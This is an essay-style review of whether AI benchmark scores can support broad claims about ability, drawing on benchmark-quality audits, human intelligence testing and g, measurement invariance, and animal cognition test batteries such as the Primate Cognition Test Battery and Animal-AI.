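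### What reviewers found in existing benchmarks

The review by Bean and colleagues found that many published benchmarks fell short of these standards. For the review, 29 experts read papers on 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% had a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were of concepts whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined range of possible items, while 12.3% used only readily available data. Random sampling isn't the only sensible method, and 55.2% chose at least some items to cover a range set out beforehand. Statistics was the weakest area, with just 16.0% using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These figures are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately,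 at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define what the benchmark measures, and score its parts separately.
2. Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limitations of any data taken from older tests.
5. Check for contamination and hold some items back.
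6. Report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models.
7. Study the errors to see whether they come from the ability in question.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K. GSM8K's designers wrote new problems, had people check them and ran models several times. But the problems require reading comprehension, reasoning and arithmetic together, so a wrong answer doesn't show which was missing. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much reading and reasoning each problem needs, and letting models answer with an expression such as 96 ÷ 16 for the scoring software to calculate. They also note that nobody analyzed the errors when the benchmark came out. These repairs would take little work and would make a GSM8K score more informative about reasoning, though only the kind that grade-school word problems involve.

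*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed whether other people could understand, run and maintain 24 benchmarks, scoring each benchmark 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each of 46 criteria. For 14 of them, the developers had neither run a model more than once nor reported any uncertainty, and 17 lacked an easy way to reproduce the original results. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic subjects, had the lowest average score, 5.5, while GPQA averaged 11.0. Model developers routinely reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

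### Whether practice has improved

More recent audits only partly answer the question, because they cover different kinds of papers. Anand examined 227 papers from 2024 to 2026 that used a language model as the judge to compare systems. Between 46% and 67% reported some uncertainty, depending on who coded the papers, and at most a fifth reported whether the evaluation was run more than once. The share reporting uncertainty is much higher than the 16.0% that Bean and colleagues found, but many of Anand's papers use existing benchmarks instead of introducing new ones, so the gap may not reflect any change over time.

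Akhtar and colleagues found weak evidence that benchmarks are improving. Of the 60 they studied, the 40 with documented faults, such as wrong answers or contamination, were 52 months old on average, while the rest averaged 31 months. Designers may have become more careful, or people may just have had longer to find faults in the older tests.

The field has moved toward designs that are harder to get right. In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) counted 5,734 papers that introduced or updated a benchmark in the first eight months of 2026, up from 1,683 in the same months of 2024. The share using language models as scorers rose from 25.8% to 40.3%, and the share testing agents, which use tools or take actions, rose from 9.0% to 28.3%. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi (2026) graded well-known papers on how fully they described their tests.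 Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and four on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. Twelve papers are too few to represent the field, but when such details are missing, two labs can easily get different scores for the same model and be unable to tell why.

### What better design leaves open

Critics can accept all these repairs and still object that good design supports only the narrow claim. A benchmark can have correct answers, thousands of items and excellent documentation without anyone knowing how far success on it generalizes. GPQA, for example, did well in *BetterBench*, but Salaudeen and colleagues found little support for reading its scores as a measure of general reasoning. The two findings are compatible because Reuel and colleagues say that judging construct validity was beyond the scope of *BetterBench*.

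Desai and colleagues' results make the objection more concrete. Two benchmarks labeled "reasoning" produced model rankings about as similar as those from a "reasoning" benchmark and a "knowledge" benchmark. Correcting a benchmark's answers or adding items wouldn't settle which ability it measures, or whether reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities in language models. Settling those questions requires comparing benchmarks, with a prior view of what the comparisons should show.

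The objection is sound against anyone who offers good design as a complete defense of claims 3 and 4. But broad claims also depend on good design, because faults in individual benchmarks can distort comparisons between them. Desai and colleagues found that a shared score format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, was a better predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models than a shared label like "reasoning". If a language model grades both a mathematics test and a writing test, some of the correlation between them may come from the grading. Designers can guard against this by testing each ability in several formats and checking whether correlations between abilities persist when the scoring method changes.

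## The analogy with human intelligence tests

An intelligence test might ask someone to complete a pattern of shapes, define some words and repeat a string of digits. Few jobs involve any of these tasks, yet psychologists use the scores to judge how well people reason and how well they will do at work. A defender of ability-level readings can turn this precedent into an argument:

1. Human intelligence tests, like benchmarks, consist of a small and rather odd set of items.
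2. Their scores nevertheless support claims that reach far beyond those items.
3. What justifies those claims is evidence about how the scores relate to one another and to performance elsewhere.
4. Researchers could collect the same kinds of evidence for AI benchmarks.
5. So benchmark scores could also support claims that reach far beyond their items.

The conclusion is only that benchmark scores could support such claims. Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, but people disagree about how strong the human evidence is and whether something about AI models prevents researchers from collecting the same kind of evidence for them.

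### The correlations behind g

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces the human evidence back to *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (Spearman, 1904). Charles Spearman observed that scores on dissimilar mental tests correlated positively, a pattern now called the positive manifold, and proposed that a single general intelligence explained it. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between tests of different abilities. The common factor that psychologists calculate from such scores, called g, typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's results.

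These two ranges should be similar. If every pair of tests in a battery correlates 0.45, a single factor that correlates 0.67 with each test would produce those correlations. The square of a test's correlation with the factor is the share of the test's variation that the factor accounts for, which here is also about 45%. The other 55% comes from narrower abilities, skills specific to one test, and chance.

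The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model places about 16 broad abilities below g, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems, such as pattern puzzles), comprehension-knowledge (which vocabulary tests measure), visual processing (such as rotating shapes in the mind) and short-term memory (such as repeating digits). A psychologist can therefore say that someone has a high g but a poor memory for digits.

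### Different tests, nearly the same factor

In 1927 Spearman gave the name "indifference of the indicator" to the idea that it hardly matters which tests go into a battery, because any varied set leads to much the same g. Haworth and colleagues (2009) relied on this idea to combine six twin studies from four countries that had used different tests.

The best way to check whether different test batteries measure the same general factor, or g, is to give several batteries to the same people. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues did this with three batteries in 2004 and found that the three g factors correlated perfectly. *Still just 1 g* (Johnson and colleagues, 2008) repeated the study with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones. Nearly all the correlations between the g factors were at least 0.95. The exceptions all involved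 the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar kinds of pattern puzzle, and the lowest was 0.77. *Are the General Factors From Different Child and Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?* (Floyd and colleagues, 2013) also found strong correlations between the general factors of six such tests.

These results partly answer the objection that nobody has a list of all mental tasks to sample fairly from. If very different selections of tasks rank people in almost the same order, the choice of tasks can't matter much. But the Culture Fair Test shows that the tasks within a battery must differ from one another. Most single benchmarks, including GSM8K and FrontierMath Tier 4, are closer to that test than to a full battery. The precedent therefore supports inferring general ability from a wide range of benchmarks, not from one score.

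In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) illustrates the limits of g by comparing it with physical fitness. People's results in sprinting, swimming and sit-ups would probably correlate, and the common factor would match what we ordinarily mean by fitness. Yet even the fittest person could not survive on Venus. Similarly, g summarizes success at the kinds of task people can do and care about, and it may not predict success at anything else.

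### Predicting performance at work

The correlations between tests could arise just because some people are good at taking tests. Psychologists therefore also compare test scores with other outcomes, above all job performance. For many years the standard estimate of the correlation between general ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why they lowered the estimate to 0.31 in 2022.

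Their main reason was that earlier researchers had applied a correction too widely. When an employer hires people with high test scores, its employees have similar scores, which weakens the measured correlation between scores and performance. If the true correlation among applicants is 0.40, and the scores of those hired are only two-thirds as spread out, the correlation among employees will be about 0.28, and researchers are right to correct it to 0.40. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees, whom the employer had almost never chosen by that test, so their scores were probably nearly as spread out as those of applicants. A correlation of 0.28 in such a study is roughly the true figure, so raising it to 0.40 overstates the connection.

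| What the employer uses | Correlation with job performance, 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Samples of the work itself | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The figure for general ability has since fallen again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and gives a correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. If test scores and performance both follow a bell curve, someone in the top half of test scores has about a 67% chance of being in the top half of performers at a correlation of 0.51, 60% at 0.31 and 57% at 0.22.

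Other psychologists blame the measure of performance, which is usually a supervisor's rating. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) reanalyzed a set of older studies in which general ability correlated 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but 0.49 with hands-on tests of the job's tasks. They argue that ability tests predict how well people can do the work, and that supervisors' ratings also reflect many other things. Sackett and colleagues object that hands-on tests measure employees' best performance rather than their usual performance. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) continued to answer critics in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

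Both sides accept that scores on a few puzzles partly predict performance in jobs that involve no puzzles, so their dispute doesn't refute premise 2. But the predictions apply to many jobs without being very accurate, so expectations of benchmarks should be modest. A company that needs a model to prepare tax returns should probably test it on tax returns, because the best predictors in the table are mostly specific to the job. General measures are more useful when there is no job-specific test to give. As Sackett and colleagues note, job knowledge tests and work samples don't suit applicants who will learn the work after they start. A similar problem arises with tasks that nobody has yet tried to give to a model.

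AI researchers have plenty of correlations between benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac, for example, found strong positive correlations across tests in the scores of 591 language models. Comparisons of benchmark scores with real work are much scarcer. Hong's trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office is the right kind of evidence, but estimating a correlation would require many more models.

### Models are not a natural population

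Unlike people, who belong to one species and develop in broadly similar ways, AI models are products. Krakauer points out that developers design each new model to improve on the last, train many models on overlapping text from the internet, and tune them to do well on known benchmarks. Any of these practices could make scores on different benchmarks rise together. Suppose the models of 2020 all score about 20% in mathematics and reading, and those of 2024 all score about 80%. Scores in the two subjects will correlate strongly across the whole group, even if they don't correlate at all among models from the same year.

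Psychologists face the same problem with children, since older children do better than younger ones at almost everything. Haworth and colleagues adjusted each score for age because the average age of the twins in their six studies ranged from 6 to 18. AI researchers can likewise compare models that came out at about the same time, although this leaves them fewer models to work with.

The population of models is harder to define. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. Treating every variant as a separate test-taker is a bit like studying human ability in a handful of families with hundreds of near-identical twins. Ilić and Gignac tried to reduce this problem by cutting their collection from 3,862 models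 to 591. Their results barely changed when they used a looser cut, so near-copies probably did not create their factor. Still, nobody can say what larger population those 591 models represent, or whether the next generation will show the same pattern. Evidence about benchmarks may need renewing every year, whereas evidence about human tests stays useful for decades because people change slowly.

Researchers have a large advantage with models because they can experiment on them in ways that psychologists mostly cannot with people. They can change a model's training data. They can also reorder the answer options and run the same test again, and a model that starts afresh each time has no memory of the last attempt.

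### Whether the items measure the same thing

Even with two well-defined groups, an item may measure one thing in people and another in models. Suppose a reasoning question depends on knowing the rules of baseball. An American and an Indian who reason equally well will not be equally likely to get it right, so comparing their scores would be unfair. A test has measurement invariance if this never happens, that is, if two test-takers with the same level of the ability are equally likely to give any particular answer, whatever group they belong to:

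P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability)

One way to check is to assume that each score on an item follows the formula

X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the ability and ε is whatever else affects the score. The loading, λ, is how strongly the score depends on the ability. If ξ is scaled so that zero is the average ability, α is the expected score at that average. Researchers estimate α and λ separately for each group. If λ differs, the score depends more strongly on the ability in one group than in the other. If only α differs, the item is easier for one group at the same level of ability, so comparing average scores is misleading.

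Sühr and colleagues tried this with a personality questionnaire. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks people whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so that trait accounted for 36% of the variation in answers. Over 100 runs of GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation, and the item loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism. Treating 100 runs of one model as 100 people is questionable, as Sühr and colleagues acknowledge, because the runs may differ only by chance. But their earlier study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), also found loadings unlike those of people, and varying the answers in other ways, such as telling the model to play different characters, did not produce the human pattern. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent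 Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with large human samples on tests of personality and attitudes to risk, and concluded that the models' apparent profiles came mostly from the tests.

Personality questionnaires are especially easy to criticize as tests of models, because they have no right answers. A model that chooses "agree a little", or 4 out of 5, for both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" will score 4 on the first and 2 on the second, since the scoring reverses the second item. Its average is 3, much like a typical person's, even though it gave the same answer twice. No such response pattern would produce 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so the personality studies are only indirect evidence about ability tests.

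The problem can arise in ability tests too. Sühr and colleagues cite evidence that language models do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, a factor unrelated to how well they reason. They also argue that researchers can't assume invariance even between models. MMLU, the test of academic subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If model A gets 80% in law and 50% in chemistry, and model B gets 60% and 90%, A wins by about 76% to 64% over all these questions. If the two subjects counted equally, B would win by 75% to 65%. Extra legal training would widen A's lead, but few people would say it had made A more intelligent.

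Only some claims based on test scores require the test to work the same way for models and people. One is the claim that a model reasons better than 90% of law graduates because it outscored 90% of them on an exam. The claim that one model reasons better than another only requires the exam to work the same way for those two models. Someone who wants to predict which models will do well at some kind of legal work can check the prediction directly, without comparing models with people.

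### Practice and bought skill

Intelligence tests also rely on people not having practiced for them. A student who spends a month on pattern puzzles may get much better at them without improving at vocabulary or remembering digits. Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier distinguished "gains in g" from "empty gains" in the title of a talk at the ISIR (2006) conference on intelligence research. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues argued in 2007 that gains from retaking or training for intelligence tests are empty, since they tend to be smallest on the tests that reflect g most strongly. The same check works for models. A gain is empty if training on one benchmark raises a model's score there but not on others that supposedly measure the same ability.

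Machines can practice far longer than people can. OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, trained for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It beat top players, but it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found reliable ways to defeat it. Chollet uses this case to argue that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill, either with training data or by building their own knowledge into the system. His simplest example is a program that stores a huge number of game situations with a good move for each, then handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one and playing its move. With enough stored situations, the program could play very well but would be useless at everything else.

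The most important part of Chollet's argument is his explanation of why skill is better evidence of general abilities in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that would also have served for learning many other things. The player's skill is therefore good evidence of those abilities. A chess program may have acquired the same skill without using any of them. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. On this view, two models with equal scores may differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a thousand times as much practice.

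Defenders can reply that test designers can use tasks that the developers don't know about, as Chollet himself recommends. Researchers can also give every model the same extra training on a type of task before testing, much as a school might give every pupil the same practice booklet, so that differences in preparation matter less. Some skill is also hard to gain by preparing for specific tasks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had no answers to look up when it settled two of the open Erdős conjectures. Chollet's 2019 judgment that systems of this type could only handle new examples of familiar tasks no longer fits the best of them, but his reason for distrusting scores on tasks that developers can prepare for still holds.

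Chollet accepts part of the analogy with human testing. He would keep its varied batteries, unfamiliar tasks, and standards of reliability and validity, but would not use the human list of abilities as a strict template. He would also drop tests of acquired abilities such as reading, because an AI system that learns efficiently should be able to pick those up.

### Achievement or intelligence

In 2024, Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai drew a related distinction between intelligence and achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and expertise. Ilić and Gignac report that the 2024 definition of artificial intelligence was a system's maximal capacity to complete new standardized tasks that have correct answers. Because language models learn from so much text, few test questions are new to them, and Gignac and Szodorai suspected that the scores show achievement more than intelligence. Douglas Detterman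 had raised a similar doubt in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which it was built to play. He proposed that experts on intelligence write a new set of IQ tests for such machines. In the harder version of his challenge, nobody could add data or programs after seeing the test.

In people, achievement is a sign of ability. Cucina and Hayes calculate that job knowledge correlates at 0.50 with general ability, presumably because people who learn faster know more after similar training. Achievement is weaker evidence of ability in models, because their training varies widely in amount and content. One model may know more medicine than another only because its developer supplied more medical text.

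But an ability-level reading doesn't have to be a claim about intelligence. A doctor's expertise is an achievement, and it explains the doctor's success with new patients. Likewise, a model that has learned to solve many kinds of new mathematical problems is good at mathematics in the sense of claim 3, however much training it took. The objection has more force against a prediction that the model will quickly master a field it wasn't trained in. Ilić and Gignac sensibly called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement.

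### What a test made for AI can borrow

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to an AI model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They think it is a similar mistake to treat a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human trait, and they want researchers to stop doing this and develop tests for AI instead.

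They are right about many of the comparisons that companies and newspapers make. Language models have done well on the bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practice, but a judge in Wyoming has sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that AI had made up. Examiners never needed to test for this, because people who know enough law to pass rarely invent cases. Much of what we can infer about a person from a pass mark depends on how skills go together in people, so we can't automatically infer the same things about a model from its score.

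None of this conflicts with premise 4. Sühr and colleagues would build a proper test for AI by the same procedure used for human tests: define the trait, write items for a particular population, try them on a sample, check whether the answers correlate as expected, and see whether the scores predict behavior. They also recommend the professional standards for educational and psychological testing as a model. They would mainly drop the human traits. Anxiety, for example, may mean nothing in a language model, and some of the most important differences between models may have no human name.

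Freiesleben would start from the human list of abilities, partly so that words like "reasoning" keep their usual meaning. Ilić and Gignac's study shows the risk of this approach. They chose 12 tests to represent four broad human abilities, but apart from the general factor they could identify only one group, which combined reading with specialized knowledge. Their reasoning tests were poor, since two of the three were about mathematics. The study therefore doesn't prove that models lack a separate reasoning ability, but it does show that we can't tell what a test measures in a model just from its human label.

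The IQ score is the clearest example of a part of human testing that should not be applied to AI models. It ranks a person among other people, so a score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of them. Giving a model an IQ of 130 shows where it would rank if it were a person, but the predictions that psychologists attach to that rank come from studies of people. A developer could instead report how a model ranks among models released the same year on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks, and how well such rankings have predicted success at real work.

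## Test batteries for animals as a precedent

Some AI researchers think the methods of comparative psychology, the study of the minds of different species, are a better precedent for benchmarks than IQ testing. Comparative psychologists can't give a chimpanzee a vocabulary test or assume that an animal solves a problem the way a person would, yet they conclude that some animals can track hidden objects or learn by watching others. These AI researchers argue that a claim about an animal's ability rests on ruling out other explanations of its success, not on its resemblance to people. If researchers can do the same for a model, its score can support a claim about its ability, even if the model works nothing like a person.

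### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. When his owner or even a stranger asked him a sum, he tapped out the answer with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him under different conditions and published the findings in 1907. Hans was usually right if he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer, and he usually failed otherwise. Pfungst found that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and that Hans stopped tapping when they straightened up a little at the right number.

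Pfungst made changes that removed the cues from people's posture but left the arithmetic the same. This revealed that Hans was impressively good at reading human posture, rather than at arithmetic. Asking him a thousand more sums in the usual way wouldn't have shown this, because he would have got most of them right.

### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, wanted to know whether people are simply more intelligent than other apes in general. If so, young children should beat apes by about as much on physical problems as on social ones. They gave the same 16 tasks, called the Primate Cognition Test Battery, to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. None of them had seen the tasks before. Ten tasks were about space, quantities and causes, and six were about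 communicating with others, learning from them and understanding what they intend. These are some of the results:

| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward after its location changes | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
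| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children were far ahead on the social tasks but level with the chimpanzees on the physical ones, so Herrmann and colleagues rejected the idea that people differ from apes only in general intelligence. However, the equal averages on the physical tasks didn't mean equal physical abilities, because chimpanzees were three times as likely as children to succeed with the stick and much worse at using noise.

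Chimpanzees scored 68% on the physical tasks and 36% on the social ones, but guessing could succeed on 90% of the physical tasks and only a third of the social ones. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show that chimpanzees are worse at social problems than physical ones. Comparisons between species on the same task are safer.

The noise task shows how controls narrow the possible explanations for a success. The experimenter hides food in one of two cups and shakes a cup. A chimpanzee that picks the right cup may have worked out from the sound where the food was, or it may have smelled the food, favored one side, or read the experimenter's posture, as Hans did. Varying the food's position controls for a preference for one side. Results from other tasks in the battery help rule out smell and posture. Chimpanzees were right 95% of the time when they only had to remember where the food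 was, but 61% of the time in the noise task. If smell or posture had reliably given the food away, they should have done well on both. The children got only 55% on a task in which the hiding places rotated, so they weren't reading the answers from the experimenter either.

The chimpanzee might also just like cups that rattle. So in some trials the experimenter shakes the empty cup, which makes no sound, and the chimpanzee has to choose the other one. An animal that reliably succeeds in both versions is using sound, or its absence, as a sign of where food is. It may have learned this from years of handling containers, so success doesn't show that it understands what causes noises in general.

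The 61% also doesn't show how many chimpanzees can do this, because the figure combines both versions. Six trials are too few to judge one animal, because a chimpanzee guessing between two cups would get at least five right about 11% of the time.

### Tasks that belong together in one species but not another

Herrmann and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2010 to see which tasks the same individuals tended to do well on. They left out the stick task and analyzed the other 15. In the children, the tasks fell into three groups: spatial, physical and social. The chimpanzees had a similar spatial group, but their second group mixed physical and social tasks. So "social cognition" was a reasonable name for one way the children differed from one another, but the analysis found nothing in the chimpanzees that fit the name. Human labels for AI benchmarks can mislead for the same reason.

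Later work with apes supports the same conclusion. In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026) tested 48 apes from four species on six tasks over a year and a half. Individual differences were mostly stable. The nonsocial tasks correlated with one another, but the social tasks correlated neither with them nor with each other. Bohn says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other* that nobody has built tests specifically for the different parts of ape cognition.

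Whether chimpanzees also have a general factor depends partly on the statistical method. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes a study in which William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees 13 of the battery's tasks. One analysis of the scores seemed to show separate factors and no general one, while another showed a general factor, and both can be correct descriptions of the scores.

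Suppose every task correlates 0.6 with a general factor. Spatial tasks also correlate 0.4 with a second factor, and all other tasks correlate −0.4 with it. Two tasks of the same kind will then correlate 0.52 (0.36 + 0.16), and two of different kinds will correlate 0.20 (0.36 − 0.16). But the same correlations would appear if there were no general factor, only a spatial factor and a nonspatial one, with each task correlating about 0.71 with its own factor and 0.14 with the other. Statisticians call switching between such descriptions rotation. Burkart and colleagues recommend the unrotated version when looking for a general factor. This is a sensible convention, but following it can't establish that the general factor is the real cause.

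### General factors in mice and other animals

The best evidence within a single species comes from mice. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks that made different demands on the senses and on movement, including telling odors apart, learning to fear a signal and finding their way. According to *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, a later account of this work, performance correlated positively across all the tasks, and one factor accounted for 38% of the differences between the mice.

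That sounds close to the 40% to 50% typical of human intelligence tests, but the comparison flatters the mice. Animal researchers mostly use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. If there are *k* tests and every pair correlates *r*, the share it captures is

share = [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*

Even five uncorrelated tests would give 20%. If the 38% is a share of this kind, it implies an average correlation of about 0.22, roughly half that between human tests. Ten tests with the same average correlation would give about 30%.

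Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between measures of animal cognition and found an average of about 0.19. They regard this as fairly weak support for general intelligence in animals, and warn in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* that researchers can easily misapply methods that reduce many scores to a few. The formula also helps to reconcile this low average with reports of general factors in animals, since five tests with a correlation of 0.19 would still produce a component capturing 35% of the variation. A factor that "explains a third of the variance" may be of little help in predicting one ability from another.

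The weak general factor in mice could exist because some mice are calmer or fitter, and so do better at everything. Burkart and colleagues report that Matzel's group tested 43 mice on 21 measures, including balance, running speed and reactions to stress. Fear, fitness and the senses didn't explain the factor, although mice that explored more tended to score higher. Giving mice a drug that reduces anxiety made them explore more but didn't improve their learning. In other experiments, training the mice's working memory raised their general scores. These results are much better evidence for a shared learning ability than the 38% alone, but one study of 60 mice found no general factor.

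Researchers can also compare species instead of individuals. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, searched over 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing new behavior, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food, and added published records of deception. They adjusted the counts for how much each species had been studied. Across 62 species, correlations among the five measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, and one component captured 65% of the variation. Species' scores on this component correlated with their brain volume and with how well they learned in captivity.

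These correlations are strong, but they partly depend on what observers noticed and thought worth publishing. Primatologists who expect apes to be clever may report more clever behavior by apes, and adjusting for the amount of research wouldn't remove that bias. Apes scored well above monkeys on Reader and colleagues' general measure. However, *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons had results largely comparable to those of apes on the battery. Eighteen monkeys are too few to overturn the broader pattern, but their results are a reason not to read that pattern as a simple ranking of intelligence.

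A general factor across species also doesn't imply one within a species. Chimpanzees may use tools and deceive one another more than lemurs do, even if the chimpanzees that are best with tools are no better than others at deception. *A Modular Mind?* mixed the two kinds of comparison by analyzing 99 individuals from seven primate species together, and found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues suspect that noisy individual scores and the similarity of the species hid the factor. They also point out that a general factor tends to explain more of the variance when the range of species is wider. Similarly, mixing old and new AI models strengthens the correlations between benchmarks.

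Some critics object to the whole approach. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, so finding it in a set of scores can't show how minds work or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar point in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Burkart and colleagues partly agree, since they want researchers to check any general factor against evidence from outside the battery. They think researchers have increasingly done this for rodents but hardly at all for primates. The animal research therefore gives only modest support to claim 4, that an AI model is generally capable, and is more useful as a precedent for testing particular abilities carefully.

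### Animal tests for AI systems

The most direct attempt to apply these methods to AI was the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition. Crosby, Beyret and colleagues describe it in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (2020). Entrants built programs to control an agent that looked for food in a simulated arena with walls, ramps and see-through barriers. They could practice in arenas of their own design and knew what kinds of object might appear, but the organizers kept the test arenas secret. The tests came in ten categories, from simply fetching food to remembering where it had disappeared.

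*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10, who played some of the tests as a video game, with 30 AI agents, including the competition's two best. The children and the agents did about equally well at basic navigation, and both did badly with tools. The children did much better when they had to take a detour, find food by elimination or keep track of something hidden. The navigation results act as a control, because agents that failed everything might just have been bad at steering. These agents could steer, so their failures on hidden food are better evidence that they couldn't keep track of it.

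Those agents learned by trial and error in the arena, and their scores are not evidence about current language models. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf and colleagues (2024) let language models control the agent. The models could complete some of the tasks without special training but did worse than the children. Newer models may well do better, but the design would still be useful because a tester can build a new arena whenever an old one becomes familiar.

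Shevlin and Halina warn AI researchers against casually borrowing terms such as "theory of mind", the ability to understand what others believe and want, in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care* (2019). Comparative psychologists have argued for decades about whether a chimpanzee that follows someone's gaze understands that the person sees something or has just learned that looking that way is often worthwhile. A program that predicts where a simulated character will move next raises the same question. If its developers say that it has a theory of mind, readers may assume that it can do everything the term implies in people. The developers could instead describe only what they tested, for example by saying that the program "predicts the movements of simple agents".

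In a 2025 talk, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommended that AI researchers borrow methods from the study of babies and animals, including control experiments and new variations on a task. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave models puzzles about changes to colored grids and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the grids came as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but more of their rules relied on superficial features. When the grids came as images, accuracy fell sharply, though the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the rules with text and understated it with images.

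### Differences between animals and models

Unlike a chimpanzee, a language model may well have been trained on Herrmann and colleagues' paper. It could then pass a written version of the noise task by recalling how such experiments work. Using new cups and foods wouldn't prevent this, because the solution would stay the same. The tester would have to change which answer is right, for example by padding the cups so that the food makes no sound.

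An animal psychologist can list most of the likely alternative explanations for a success, such as smell, posture and past rewards, and design a control for each, but nobody knows the full list for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Passing every control that a tester has thought of is good evidence of an ability, but it leaves more doubt about a model than about a chimpanzee. We also share recent ancestors with chimpanzees, which is some reason to expect similar behavior to come from similar mechanisms. A language model's answers resemble ours because it learned from our writing, so the resemblance is weaker evidence about how it produces them.

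A battery designed around one species can also mislead about another. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans built and ran their battery, and that they chose its social tasks for their relevance to human culture. They respond that earlier studies found no significant effect of using a human partner instead of another ape, and that the apes were bolder than the children in the test setting. But they also note that dogs, bred to live with people, do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. A ranking of chimpanzees and dogs by general intelligence would therefore depend on how many tasks of each kind the battery contained, just as two models' ranking on MMLU can depend on its mix of subjects.

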